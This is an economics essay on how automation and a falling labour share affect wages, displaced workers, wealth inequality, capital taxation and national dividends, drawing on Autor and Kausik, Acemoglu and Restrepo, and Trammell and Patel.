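In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that the fall in labour's share has raised American wages. They start from the fact that hourly pay equals labour's share times output per hour.

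They assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling capital and labour doubles output. The economy can use a range of technologies, each with its own labour share. Capital per hour of work and general productivity stay fixed, so a lower share means production relies more on the existing capital and less on people.

Automation then lowers wages by cutting labour's share, but can raise them by increasing output. Cutting the share from 60 to 59 per cent lowers wages by 1.7 per cent if output stays the same, so wages rise if the more automated technology raises output by more than that. Wages can't keep rising as the share falls to zero, because workers would then earn nothing however much the economy produced. If output is also low enough when the share is very high, wages peak at a share somewhere in between.

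Autor and Kausik prove that, for a given range of technologies, the wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour of work. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, their model gives a simple formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

wage-maximising share = 1 ÷ ln(capital per hour of work)

They then fitted a more general version to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. Labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the share, for example from 60 to 59.4 per cent, raises wages by 2.4 per cent. The share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year between 1954 and 2019, which by their calculation accounts for 16 per cent of real wage growth over that period. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held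 wages back.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. Their American results imply about $220 of capital per hour of work. The logarithm of 220 is 5.4, so the formula puts the wage-maximising share at about 19 per cent, far below any actual share. In thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.22 per hour. The logarithm of 0.22 is negative, so the formula would then imply that a lower labour share always reduces wages.

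These results depend on whether capital is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars, and a real economic relationship can't depend on that choice. The problem comes from holding general productivity fixed while the technology changes, which assumes that every technology produces the same output in an economy with exactly one unit of capital per hour. Modern economies have far more than one dollar of capital per hour but less than a thousand, so automation looks enormously productive when the unit is a dollar and harmful when it is a thousand dollars. The regression doesn't estimate the amount of capital per hour at which all technologies would produce the same output. The finding for twelve countries and the figure of 16 per cent are therefore weak evidence, although the basic argument that automation can raise output enough to raise wages is still correct.

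### When capital adjusts slowly

A better argument that automation raises average pay in the long run starts from the fact that prices match costs in a competitive economy. If a new technology makes production cheaper and the cost of capital stays the same, wages have to rise until costs match prices again. A saving of 3 per cent of total costs raises wages by about 5 per cent if labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs. In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) use formal models to reach the similar conclusion that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. They also think it unlikely that technology would lower every worker's wages, though some workers can lose a great deal.

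This argument holds only if there is enough new capital to keep the cost of capital from rising. In the earlier example of an economy with ten tasks and an elasticity of one between them, people do six tasks and machines do four. Machines then become able to do a fifth task for half of what workers cost. At first the economy has only its existing machines, which now have to cover five tasks.

| | Before | Fifth task automated, same number of machines | After machines accumulate |
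|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 105 | 138 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Labour income | 60 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| Return on each machine | 100 | 131 | 100 |

In this example, labour's share falls by ten percentage points at once, so output has to rise by 20 per cent for workers to break even. It rises by only 5 per cent at first, and pay falls by 12.5 per cent. The high return on machines then attracts investment. Once the stock of machines has grown by 72 per cent, their return is back where it started and pay is 15 per cent above its original level. Allen's account of the Engels' pause in industrial Britain follows much the same course, though Crafts disputes that labour's share fell. Autor and Kausik hold capital fixed when they estimate the effect of a lower share, so their result should be compared with the middle column, where pay falls.

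More capital doesn't always raise pay either. It does when technology is fixed, because each worker has more to work with. But Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, shows in theory that abundant capital can also lead firms to develop and adopt more automation, which can be enough to lower wages. In his growth model, a higher saving rate reduces wages at first and can slow their later growth, although they still rise in the long run. He doesn't estimate how often more capital lowers wages.

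Automation might also make existing equipment obsolete faster than savers replace it. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an unfavourable case in which depreciation roughly triples, low-skilled workers find it harder to move up, and few households own the gains. The economy ends up with less capital and lower consumption than without automation. With larger productivity gains, slower obsolescence and wider ownership, capital and consumption both end up higher than without automation. Bayraktar chose the assumptions about obsolescence and skills to illustrate these cases, so the results help identify which conditions matter but are not a forecast of which case will occur.

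### Efficient and inefficient causes

All these results assume competitive markets. Autor and Kausik accept that if market power lowers labour's share, wages should fall without a compensating gain in output. Karabarbounis's own verdict depends heavily on what caused the decline.

If technology caused the fall in labour's share, he argues, total welfare must have risen. Firms could have kept the old mix of workers and machines, so they must have switched because the new mix was more efficient. He allows one exception. Cheap capital could lead a country to accumulate too much of it, which happens when the country invests more each year than its capital earns. In his preliminary tests, investment has not generally exceeded capital's income, so he doubts that this has happened in many countries.

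Weaker competition can lower total income as well as labour's share. In the earlier example, a rise in markups from 1 to 1.1 lowers labour's share from 65 to 59 per cent, so output would have to grow by 10 per cent for workers to earn as much as before. But if the elasticity of substitution is one and the cost of capital doesn't change, firms buy less capital, output per worker falls by about 5 per cent, and pay falls by about 14 per cent. Karabarbounis adds that firms sheltered from competition may let their costs rise, and that when markups differ between firms, those with the highest markups have too few workers and machines. Weaker bargaining power, by contrast, may only transfer income from workers to owners.

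Markups are hard to classify because some, like those of software companies, fund innovation. If other firms learn from the innovator's work, the markup even acts as a subsidy for innovation, which the economy would otherwise have too little of. Labour's share would fall whether or not the markup funds innovation, but a policy that forced prices down would help workers if it doesn't and might slow growth if it does.

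Karabarbounis's argument about technology concerns the total, and he says the gains are uneven. Cheaper machines raise the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, because skilled workers are harder to replace and more useful alongside the machines. A larger total makes it possible to compensate those who lose, but the market doesn't compensate them by itself.

### Automation that saves little

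The claim that firms switch only to more efficient methods also assumes that wages reflect what workers could produce elsewhere. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay more than that. The premium might come from union bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Firms have most to gain from automating these jobs, because the premium makes the workers expensive.

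Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, a 35 per cent premium over the $20 the worker could earn elsewhere. A machine can do the work for $18.90 an hour. The firm saves $8.10 an hour by automating, but the worker loses $7, so the economy gains only $1.10. If the machine cost $24, the firm would still automate because it would save $3, but the economy would be $4 an hour poorer because it would be using $24 of machinery to free labour worth $20.

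The premium and cost saving in the first case are those Acemoglu and Restrepo use for the United States between 1980 and 2016. The next table gives their estimates of how automation affected wages and productivity.

| Effect of automation, 1980–2016 | Ignoring lost premiums | Including lost premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Real wage of men without a degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
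| Real wage of women without a degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% |

In an earlier paper they called this kind of technology "so-so" automation, because it displaces workers without making production much cheaper. American productivity rose by about 30 per cent over the period, almost all of it from other sources, such as new products and better tools.

Output growth can also overstate the gains. In the same estimates, automation raised GDP by 14.4 per cent but consumption by less than half a per cent, because nearly all the extra output went into building and replacing equipment. With output up by that much and average pay almost unchanged, a labour share of 65 per cent would have fallen to about 57 per cent. Workers as a group would have been about as well off as before, but those without degrees lost.

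The estimates depend on the cost saving from automation and the wage premium that workers lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the 30 per cent cost saving from industrial robots and apply it to every kind of automation because they have no figures for the other kinds. If software saves more, the gains would be larger. The premium is an uncertain estimate from wage data. If it is 20 per cent, lost premiums still cancel about 60 per cent of the gains from lower costs, and if it is 50 per cent, automation lowers both average wages and productivity. The wage data support the claim that automation removes premiums. Within the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs that pay a premium are common.

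These results are hard to reconcile with Autor and Kausik's. Both pairs assume rather than measure much of what automation adds to output, but Acemoglu and Restrepo at least take their figure from studies of actual machines, so their estimate is the better guide to the past few decades. It is a weaker guide to AI, which could save far more than 30 per cent on some tasks.

### Losses to displaced workers

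Averages don't show what happens to people whose jobs disappear. Economists at Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans and identified those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Their earnings also grew by 5 percentage points less than those of workers displaced for other reasons, which is a fairer comparison because both groups had lost jobs.

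The losses last because technology reduces the value of displaced workers' skills. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills employers asked for in online vacancies to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation often require skills the worker doesn't have, so the worker moves to an occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less.

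Workers can lose when their own employer automates, even if the firm is doing well. *What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) found that workers in the Netherlands whose employers automated lost 9 per cent of a year's earnings over five years, mainly because they worked fewer days. Older workers lost more. The study found no such losses when firms invested in computers, so the harm came from automation rather than from new equipment in general.

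An occupation can shrink without displacing many of its workers. When English bootmaking mechanised in the nineteenth century, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, according to research summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Few established bootmakers lost their work, because the trade shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. By contrast, Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* cites evidence that American artisan shoemakers suffered permanent losses in lifetime earnings when machines took over their craft. The faster an occupation shrinks, the less of the decline can happen through retirement and the more people are displaced in mid-career. In the Goldman data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed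 occupations more easily.

When wages fall and later recover, the gains go largely to people other than those who bore the losses. Suppose pay follows the ten-task example, staying 12.5 per cent below its old level for ten years and then 15 per cent above it. Someone with thirty years left to work loses 1.25 years' pay in the first ten years and gains 3 years' pay in the next twenty. Someone ten years from retirement takes the same loss but retires before pay recovers.

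## Who owns the capital and whether its income can be shared

Many workers also own capital, such as a home, a pension or shares, and some of the highest earners, such as surgeons and corporate lawyers, live mainly on their pay. A rise in capital's share therefore makes incomes more unequal only if capital income is more concentrated among the rich than pay is.

Suppose the richest tenth of the population receives 25 per cent of all pay, and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while total income stays the same. The effect on inequality depends on how much of the capital this group owns.

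| Richest tenth's share of capital | Its share of total income before | Its share of total income after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 17.5% |

The five-point gain in the top row is the ten-point fall in labour's share multiplied by the gap between 75 and 25 per cent. In the bottom row, the same fall makes incomes more equal.

Owning some capital also reduces the loss for the other nine-tenths of the population. In the top row, their share of total income falls from 55 to 50 per cent, so total income has to grow by 10 per cent for them to break even. If they had only their pay, it would have to grow by 20 per cent.

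### The distribution of wealth

The United States is closest to the top row. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, the richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, the richest 1 per cent about a third, and the bottom half about 2 per cent. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited these figures in November 2026, EconoTimes reports.

In July, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) put the richest tenth's share of wealth at only 59 per cent and the bottom half's at just under 3 per cent. Barr cited a different source, the Distributional Financial Accounts, but the 59 per cent doesn't match those accounts either. The richest 1 per cent had $55.4 trillion at the end of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*), and the next 9 per cent had $63.8 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held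 by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles*). The top 1 per cent held 31.9 per cent of all wealth (CT Mirror, 2026), so the top tenth must have held 68 or 69 per cent, and Barr's 59 may be a slip for 69.

The remaining gap between 69 per cent and nearly three-quarters comes from differences in method. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that statisticians take each group's share of each asset from the survey, apply it to national totals, and forecast the shares for quarters after the latest survey, which as of July was the one published for 2022. The accounts also include traditional pensions that promise a fixed income, which the survey's measure of wealth leaves out. Neither source counts future Social Security payments, which matter most to people with little other wealth.

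Wealth is more evenly spread in Britain than in America. The Office for National Statistics found that between 2018 and 2020 the wealthiest tenth of households in Great Britain held 43 per cent of wealth and the bottom half held 9 per cent. Its survey counts private pensions of every kind, so the fairer comparison is with the American figure of 69 per cent. If the richest tenth in the example owned 43 per cent of the capital, the fall in labour's share would raise that tenth's share of income by 1.8 percentage points instead of five.

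Shares in companies are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own more than half of all stock wealth (International Business Times, *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs*, 2026). In Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, the top 1 per cent own 54 per cent, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent and the bottom half own 1 per cent. That leaves 6 per cent for households between the bottom half and the top tenth, compared with 17 per cent in the 2025 survey. The sources may treat shares in retirement accounts differently, but on either figure the top tenth owns at least four-fifths. Only 19 per cent of families owned any shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). A rise in capital's share that comes from company profits therefore goes to far fewer people than one that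 comes from the value of living in one's own home.

Part of this inequality is between people of different ages. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest group, while the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025 (Rugaber 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). Many workers with few assets at 30 will have substantial assets at 70 if their pay lets them save.

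Income inequality can also fall while labour's share is falling. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that median family income rose by 7 per cent after inflation between the two surveys, while the average fell by 6 per cent because incomes near the top fell. But each survey asks about the previous year's income, and 2021 was an exceptionally good year for selling shares at a profit, so the change may be a poor guide to the longer trend.

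### Automation and the return on wealth

The table holds ownership fixed. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation also concentrates ownership, because it raises the return on wealth.

Automation makes firms want more capital. In many growth models, savers will eventually supply any amount of it at the same return, so the gains from automation go to wages. Moll and his co-authors assume instead that families build up wealth gradually and sometimes lose it, for example when an heir spends a fortune. Firms then have to offer a permanently higher return to attract more capital. Families that keep their fortunes for a long time grow richer relative to everyone else, and wages may stagnate because part of the gain from automation goes to paying savers more.

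In the simplest version, every family earns the same pay and the economy doesn't grow in the long run. Let g be the yearly growth of a fortune (including the value of future pay) that a family keeps, and p the chance each year that a family loses its wealth. In the long run:

g ÷ p = capital's share of net income

If p is 4 per cent and capital's share of net income is 25 per cent, surviving fortunes grow by 1 per cent a year. If automation raises capital's share to 35 per cent, they grow by 1.4 per cent. The richest 1 per cent's share of income is 0.01 raised to the power of labour's share, so it rises from 3.2 to 5 per cent. If labour's share fell to 25 per cent, the richest 1 per cent would receive 32 per cent of income. These figures are too low for a real economy, where pay is also unequal, but they show how inequality can rise by more with each further fall in labour's share.

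Interest rates on government bonds fell for decades while automation spread, which seems hard to reconcile with the claim that automation raises the return on capital. Moll and his co-authors argue that the return that matters is on productive assets such as businesses, and that it has risen. Barr likewise cited research in which returns on business equity contributed to wealth inequality over decades. But a high return on businesses could also be economic profit from market power rather than a result of automation.

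Recent wealth gains among the richest Americans are consistent with the mechanism but do not confirm it. The wealth of the richest 0.1 per cent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent has grown by 68 per cent, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Much of that growth probably reflects higher share prices, which depend on expected profits as well as current ones.

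### Inequality under full automation

If labour's share approached zero, as Trammell and Patel expect under full automation, the distribution of income would match that of capital. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The American coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every kind of wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest recorded for any country, which is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

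They expect it to go higher, because different people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and a cheap house does nothing to help build robots or run data centres. Company shares would gain most, and their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.9 or more.

Under full automation, inequality would keep rising if the rich continued to save more of their income and earn higher returns than everyone else. Falling returns on capital limit this today but would no longer do so. The rich earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. When the AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion,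 about as much as the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households (Herbst, 2026, *Fourteen to One*). Before the listing, most small savers could not invest in the company directly.

The Anthropic example also counts against the idea that old fortunes will dominate, since the fortunes in it came from a company founded only a few years ago. New firms regularly take business from the companies that earlier fortunes depend on. Trammell and Patel accept this but expect it to stop once AI systems can do founders' work, because the owners of those systems would collect the gains.

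Inequality between countries could widen too. Poor countries have caught up by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. If machines could produce without workers, each country's income per person would depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

All of this assumes that AI's owners can charge for it. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr described one future in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity and its gains spread widely, and another in which a few companies win and more and more of the income goes to their owners. Competition would reduce economic profit, but the return on data centres and robots would still go to their owners.

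### Whether concentrated capital income does harm

One reason for concern is that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, $1,000 is worth ten times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $200,000. Moving income from workers to rich owners then lowers total satisfaction, as long as total income stays the same. The best objection is that total income may change. If the economy in the top row of the first table grew by 20 per cent, the other nine-tenths would have 60 instead of 55, and everyone could be better off. Keeping capital's share low would be a poor way to help them if it prevented that growth. Because an extra dollar does more for a poorer person, there would still be a reason to redistribute some of the larger total, as long as doing so didn't cost too much.

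People may also suffer from having less than others, however much they have. The economist Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans with the same income reported being less happy when their neighbours earned more. Many philosophers answer that only absolute living standards count. Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and Derek Parfit pointed out that destroying the wealth of the rich would reduce inequality without helping anyone. Their view is persuasive for food, medicine and most manufactured goods, since one person's supply needn't reduce another's. It is less persuasive for land in a popular city or influence over an election, where spending by the rich reduces what others can get. Someone whose pay doubles can still lose a home near work to a buyer whose income has risen tenfold.

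Workers could lose power as well as income. Employers and governments have to take account of people whose work they need, because those people can strike or leave. Trammell and Patel discuss the argument that democracy spread because industrialisation gave many workers this power, and that it could disappear once machines replaced them. The best objection is that political rights don't have to depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners vote, and governments in rich countries treat them generously although few of them work. Norway has remained a democracy with large oil income. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, so neither case resembles a country that no longer needs anyone's work.

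Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do damage, for example with biological weapons. In a comment on their essay, a contributor to the research project *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and would give rulers a reason to control the population more tightly. That reply seems right. Voting rights and courts protect people better than the threat of violence does, but they have to be secure before workers lose their economic leverage.

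The last concern is that inheritance would replace earning as the main source of wealth. Most people now build wealth by saving from their pay, so someone born with nothing can retire with a house and a pension. Without wages high enough to save from, people's wealth would depend on what their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. The strongest objection is that high pay also depends on luck, including inherited talent and a good upbringing, so an economy based on wages doesn't simply reward merit. But wages still give people without rich parents a chance to change their position, and full automation could remove that chance even if it left everyone comfortable.

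### Tax systems that rely on wages

These concerns would matter much less if governments could tax capital income and share out the proceeds. But many governments raise much of their revenue by taxing pay, so a falling labour share could weaken their finances just as more people needed help.

When income moves from labour to capital, the revenue a government loses depends on how much less it taxes capital. Long, who argues that the tax base is safe, assumes that labour income is taxed at 17 per cent. If 10 per cent of GDP moved from labour to capital and the government taxed it at the same rate, revenue wouldn't change. If the government taxed that income at 10 per cent instead, it would lose 0.7 per cent of GDP, which is manageable. Trammell and Patel note that rich countries generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages.

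Programmes funded by their own wage taxes are more exposed to a fall in labour's share. American payroll taxes fund most of Social Security and much of Medicare, the health programme for older people. These programmes could run short of money even while total tax revenue grew, and Congress would have to change the law to fund them another way.

Long warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research. Many firms pay for research out of their profits, and American semiconductor companies spend 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research and development. Governments can make the taxes less discouraging by letting firms deduct the full cost of research and equipment straight away.

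Under full automation, governments couldn't keep relying on wage taxes. In the earlier 30-year example, pay stays at 60 while national income grows from 100 to 758. A 17 per cent tax on pay would raise 10 per cent of national income at the start and little more than 1 per cent at the end.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They think full automation would make such a tax easier to justify, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less fair than earnings.

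They admit it would be costly. In an economy where capital alone drives growth, any tax that reduces saving also reduces growth for as long as it lasts. In the earlier example, machines worth 100 produce 30 a year, their owners reinvest half of that output, and machines worth 5 wear out each year. Suppose the government taxes the owners' income and gives the revenue to people who spend it all, while the owners reinvest half of what they have left.

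| Tax on the owners' income | Yearly growth of the stock of machines | Revenue in the first year | Revenue after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7% | 6 | 46 |
| 40% | 4% | 12 | 39 |

The higher tax raises more revenue than the lower one for about 24 years and less after that. People who own nothing are still better off with either tax than with none, so slower growth is a reason to choose the rate carefully but not to avoid the tax.

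Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers during the decades before full automation, when they still earn most of their income from wages. In his model savers require a certain return after tax, so a tax reduces the amount of capital until the return before tax is high enough to provide it. Firms have to pay that higher return, so they pay lower wages.

Suppose output is 100, labour's share is 65 per cent and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. Each 100 of capital has to earn 5 a year for savers and 5 to cover depreciation. If the savers' part is taxed at 20 per cent, it has to rise to 6.25 to leave them 5 after tax, which raises the yearly cost of capital from 10 to 11.25. In the long run output falls by 6 per cent, total pay falls from 65 to 61, and the tax raises about 3.7. Workers would end up slightly worse off even if they received all the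 revenue.

Albrecht adds that easy substitution makes the problem worse, because firms then cut back more on capital when it becomes more expensive. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it wouldn't stop them from saving less.

His argument is correct given its assumptions, and it is a good reason not to tax new investment heavily while most people depend on wages. But the assumptions are extreme. If savers accept a somewhat lower return, as they can in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's model, owners bear part of the tax. Wages also take years to fall, because existing machines and buildings remain after the tax begins. A tax on economic profit, which lets firms deduct the whole cost of their capital, leaves the return on an ordinary new investment unchanged. If market power explains much of the rise in capital's share, governments could tax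 that part with little harm to wages.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Albrecht points to taxes on consumption and land, an idea he credits to the economist Basil Halperin. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating, so it would do little about political power. A tax on natural resources can't raise more than the income from those resources, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 per cent of the world's income. They also favour high taxes on large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living.

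Competition between countries may be a bigger obstacle to taxing capital than the economics. If one of two countries raises its tax and all new investment goes to the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital in about a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, and in one year if it is 100 per cent. Robots that don't need skilled workers nearby could also operate almost anywhere. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so Trammell and Patel are not optimistic that a global tax would hold.

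The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a more basic objection, that property rights might not survive in Trammell and Patel's scenario. Ownership depends on courts, police and general consent. A large majority with no capital might vote to take it, and whoever controlled the machines might ignore the legal owners. The comment from the *Gradual Disempowerment* contributor suggests a third possibility, that AI systems would end up with the capital because they understood new kinds of assets better than people did. If Thompson is right, predictions about which families will own the capital are unreliable, and so are plans to tax them. Property law and ordinary taxes should still work for the more modest falls in labour's share that economists expect in the near future.

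### National dividends and public funds

A government can give people a standing claim to capital income instead of taxing that income every year and then deciding how to spend it. Karabarbounis has suggested a national dividend, which would share income from capital with the whole population. This fits his view that technology has raised total welfare but spread the gains unevenly, because a dividend would share some of those gains without trying to reverse the technology.

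A public investment fund can pay for such a dividend. In the first example, after labour's share has fallen to 50 per cent, the richest tenth own 75 per cent of the capital and receive 50 per cent of total income. If a public fund acquires a fifth of every owner's capital and divides the income from it equally among everyone, the richest tenth's share of total income falls to 43.5 per cent, below the 45 per cent they had before labour's share fell. If capital's share rises again, the dividend rises with it, without a new tax.

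Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and helps pay for public services, while Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A country without such a windfall could borrow to buy shares, which exposes taxpayers to losses if the shares do badly, or it could require companies to hand over shares. For investors, the second method is a tax on capital, so Albrecht's objection applies to it unless the companies are earning economic profit. A fund that buys only listed shares would also miss the early growth of private AI companies.

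Public ownership also creates political risks. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have paid smaller dividends than the traditional formula required, to fund the state budget. A fund large enough to replace most wages would own much of the economy, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that worries critics of private wealth. Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which the state owns all capital, AI-run businesses still compete with one another, and citizens receive equal payments. They see distributing power as the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy.

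For that reason they would rather spread ownership itself, for instance by giving every child some capital at birth. The United States has begun to do this on a very small scale by depositing $1,000 in an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The median American household has $215,000 in wealth, so deposits would have to be many times larger to change who owns the country's capital. Owners could also sell their capital and spend the money. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can do so, because anyone who spent their capital couldn't earn it back under full automation.
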